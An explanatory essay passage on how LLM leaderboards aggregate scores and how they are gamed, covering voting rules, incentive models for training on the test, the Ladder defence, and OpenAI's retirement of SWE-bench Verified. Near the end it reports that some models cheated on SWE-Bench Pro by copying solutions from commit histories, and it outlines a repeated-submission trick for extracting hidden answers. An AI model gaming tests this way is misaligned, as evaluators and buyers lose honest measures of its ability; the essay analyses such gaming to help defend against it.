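The rules also differ less for models near the top, whose producers probably have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares in the last column correspond to about 44 models under the mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, 5% is a single model, which must be the current leader because the leader needs no training to be first. Under the mean, two other models could reach the top by training on five subjects or fewer.

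The number of tasks may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to manipulate a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues argue that training on more tasks is more expensive and easier to detect. But anyone can download all of MMLU's subjects together, so a producer that has one probably has the other 56. Having many tasks would be a better defence if separate organisations held them, or if some were secret.

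### What mean win rate gives up

Mean win rate makes a benchmark harder to game by training but easier to game by adding entries. In the example, X ranks above R with 3 wins to 2. Suppose someone adds a model S that scores 60, 60, 55, 60 and 40. R beats S on all five tasks and gains five wins, while X beats S only on the first three and gains three. R now leads X by 7 wins to 6, although neither model's scores have changed. If models were ranked by mean score, adding S would not affect the order of X and R.

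In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off in multi-task benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagree about which models are better, the more sensitive its ranking tends to be to irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model.

HELM has used both rules. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it first chose mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales makes little sense. In 2025 the organisers chose mean scores for the HELM Capabilities leaderboard because win rates depend on which models are listed and can shift too much when a task's scores change slightly.

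Mean win rate seems better suited to a benchmark with public tasks and a list of models that the organiser controls. The mean score is probably safer if the tasks are secret but anyone can submit models.

### When majority voting gives a consistent order

Pairwise majority avoids the problem with added entries because the comparison between two models depends only on their own scores. Its weakness is that majorities can form a cycle. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard each had a Condorcet winner, so neither had a cycle at the top.

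Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined when cycles cannot occur. Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of ballots, but the ballots in a benchmark usually follow some pattern. Here the voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and brevity, that rank the same models on one subject. Any one of three conditions guarantees a consistent majority order, though the first two also require an odd number of metrics:

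- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line such that, for every metric, results get worse in both directions from that metric's best model.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one group entirely above the other, though not necessarily the same one.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

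When these conditions hold, majority voting also satisfies Arrow's requirements, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, without making any metric a dictator.

With three models, the first condition means that at least one model is never last. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. This second version of GPT-4 was never last, and it beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics. On formal logic, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each came last on one metric, and the majorities formed a cycle.

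The conditions often held when the metrics measured similar things. With three accuracy metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, they were single-peaked in only 40%, although the majority order was consistent in 81%. Most of the sets contained three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 4 of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority order and another 21 had a Condorcet winner.

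An organiser can therefore test for consistency, but shouldn't expect to find it on a long list of models. If there is no Condorcet winner, *Beyond Arrow* recommends shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Consistency does not protect against training on the test, because a producer still needs at most half of the voters.

### Why producers keep preparing for the test

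The calculations so far assume that one producer trains while its rivals do nothing. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when all producers respond to one another. It focuses on training on the test task, which means practising on material that resembles the test without using its actual questions. This is hard to detect, and many benchmarks do not forbid it.

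In their model, the organiser first decides how to run the test. Each producer then chooses how much effort to spend on preparing for it, and receives

reward for its final rank − cost of its effort.

A model's score depends on its underlying quality and on the effort its producer spends. Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher for the same effort, that effort has diminishing returns, and that catching up gets no easier for a weaker model at higher scores. They also assume that producers know the quality of one another's models.

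They prove that at any Nash equilibrium, the models rank by quality and no producer makes any effort. If a weaker model were ahead of a better one, the better model's producer could overtake it with less effort than the weaker model's producer was making. Once the models rank by quality, the last model's producer gains nothing from effort and stops. The next model up then stays ahead without effort, so its producer stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the top of the list.

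But this outcome is stable only if, for every pair of neighbours, overtaking costs at least as much as it earns. Suppose that moving from second place to first is worth 10 and overtaking costs 3. The second producer pays 3 and takes the lead, and the first producer then spends a little more to regain it. Eventually overtaking is no longer worth the cost, and the second producer gives up. The first producer then cuts the spending it no longer needs to defend its lead, which makes overtaking cheap again. If overtaking earns more than it costs for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium.

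The theorem is conditional, and nobody has measured what each rank is worth, but the paper's abstract presents the result as a fact about current benchmarks. The theorem also covers only producers who choose a definite amount of effort. If they randomised their effort, an equilibrium might exist.

The condition is plausible because a model may need very little extra training to overtake another. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. From fitted curves, they estimated that 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough for one model to overtake another.

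### Tuning every model before the test

The organiser can make it harder for one model to overtake another by using tune-before-test, which trains every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. A model that has already had such training gains little from more, while one that has not catches up. Because of diminishing returns, further effort by any producer then has less effect.

Chen and colleagues use a formula in which a model's score rises with the logarithm of effort. If two neighbouring models have the same minimum and maximum scores, the formula implies that after Δ units of tuning, the weaker model needs

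(1 + e₀) × (1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − 1 − Δ

units of effort to catch up. Here e₀ is what it would need without any tuning, and γ is how quickly it learns relative to the stronger model. For the pair that is hardest to stabilise, they estimate e₀ at 13.7 and γ at about one third. (That is slightly below their other estimate of 18 steps for the cheapest overtaking.) Four units of tuning would then raise the effort needed from about 14 to about 1,800. This would be enough to deter a producer for whom the higher place was worth 1,000 units.

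On Winogrande, 3,000 steps of tuning would raise the smallest number of extra steps from 18 to an estimated 384,668. The second figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, so its exact value means little, but the increase is convincing.

The method works only if the organiser can train the models, which for closed models requires the producer's cooperation. Training also takes computing power, and the test then partly measures how well a model learns from practice, which may not matter to a buyer who will use the model as sold. The ranking reflects quality only if better models stay ahead after equal tuning. Chen and colleagues checked this within one family of models, using size as a stand-in for quality, but this may hold less consistently across models from different producers. Tuning also doesn't cancel the advantage of a model that has memorised the test's answers, since practice on similar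 questions doesn't give its rivals those answers.

### Competition at a crowded top

Small gaps between models make overtaking easier, and the gaps at the top of Arena's leaderboard have narrowed. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analysed 422 models from 59 organisations in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

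Producers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points by which a producer trailed the leader in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points there. Models still differed in what they did well. Cohere's, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would suggest.

In Raman and colleagues' theory, producers divide their investment among several abilities and care about how often their models win battles rather than how they rank. Producers tend to build similar models if they are good at the same things, but may specialise if their strengths differ. An equilibrium exists if investment has sufficiently diminishing returns. This differs from Chen and colleagues' result largely because a win rate changes gradually, while a rank jumps when two models change places.

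It isn't clear which reward is closer to reality. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. This suggests that a producer may lose few users by dropping one place, although first place may still bring a lot of publicity. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused the convergence.

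### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

Keeping the answers secret prevents direct training on them, but a producer can still learn about them by submitting repeatedly and watching its score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A producer submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on that test, though the producer knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on a new test.

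Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in 2015, called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size and keeps a record of each contestant's best published score. When a new submission arrives, the organiser:

1. Computes its score on the secret test.
2. Publishes the score, rounded to the nearest step, if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than one step.
3. Otherwise shows only the previous best.

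With a step of 3 points, a contestant at 51% who submits random answers that score 52% learns only that the answers did not score above 54%. Nearly all of the 100 random submissions would get this response, so the contestant couldn't tell which sets of answers to reverse.

Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test questions, the best published score stays within roughly

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

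of the best true score, up to a constant factor. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so even a persistent contestant gains little. But with 100 submissions on a 500-question test, the expression is about 0.28, or 28 percentage points, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger tests. The Ladder may work well in practice on smaller ones, but it also hides real improvements of less than one step. It does nothing about answers that have already leaked.

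### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The answers to SWE-bench Verified were public from the start. Its 500 software problems come from open-source projects, and a model's fix must pass those projects' own tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having software engineers remove unsuitable tasks from an earlier version. The ranking uses the unweighted share of tasks solved, so a lead of one percentage point is only five tasks.

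On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and models' exposure to the answers during training.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task to check whether they had seen it in training. All three reproduced exact details of some task descriptions or reference solutions. Gemini recited one task's description and fix from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked for this in the strongest cases.

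OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features missing from the description.

The two problems make each other worse. On a flawed task, a correct fix may fail because it differs from the original, while a memorised copy of the original passes. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, and the software version that introduced that parameter.

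This is good evidence of exposure, but not of intent. The tasks come from public code that many companies use for training, so a model could have learned the solutions without anyone choosing to train on the test. OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure added to each model's score, so the ranking can't be corrected. OpenAI also competed on the list it was criticising, although it included its own models among those affected.

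OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these have tests that are too lenient, but earlier exposure to the tasks may explain other passes.

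The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models cheated during the test by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Neither tuning before the test nor a different averaging rule would prevent this copying. The organiser would have to remove the histories or block access to them.

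Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail, including the results of leakage checks and a second score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI published its overall findings on the two benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recompute the rankings without the broken tasks. Companies are also reporting more results on private benchmarks, whose tasks are less likely to leak, but buyers have to trust whoever holds those tasks, often the company selling the model.
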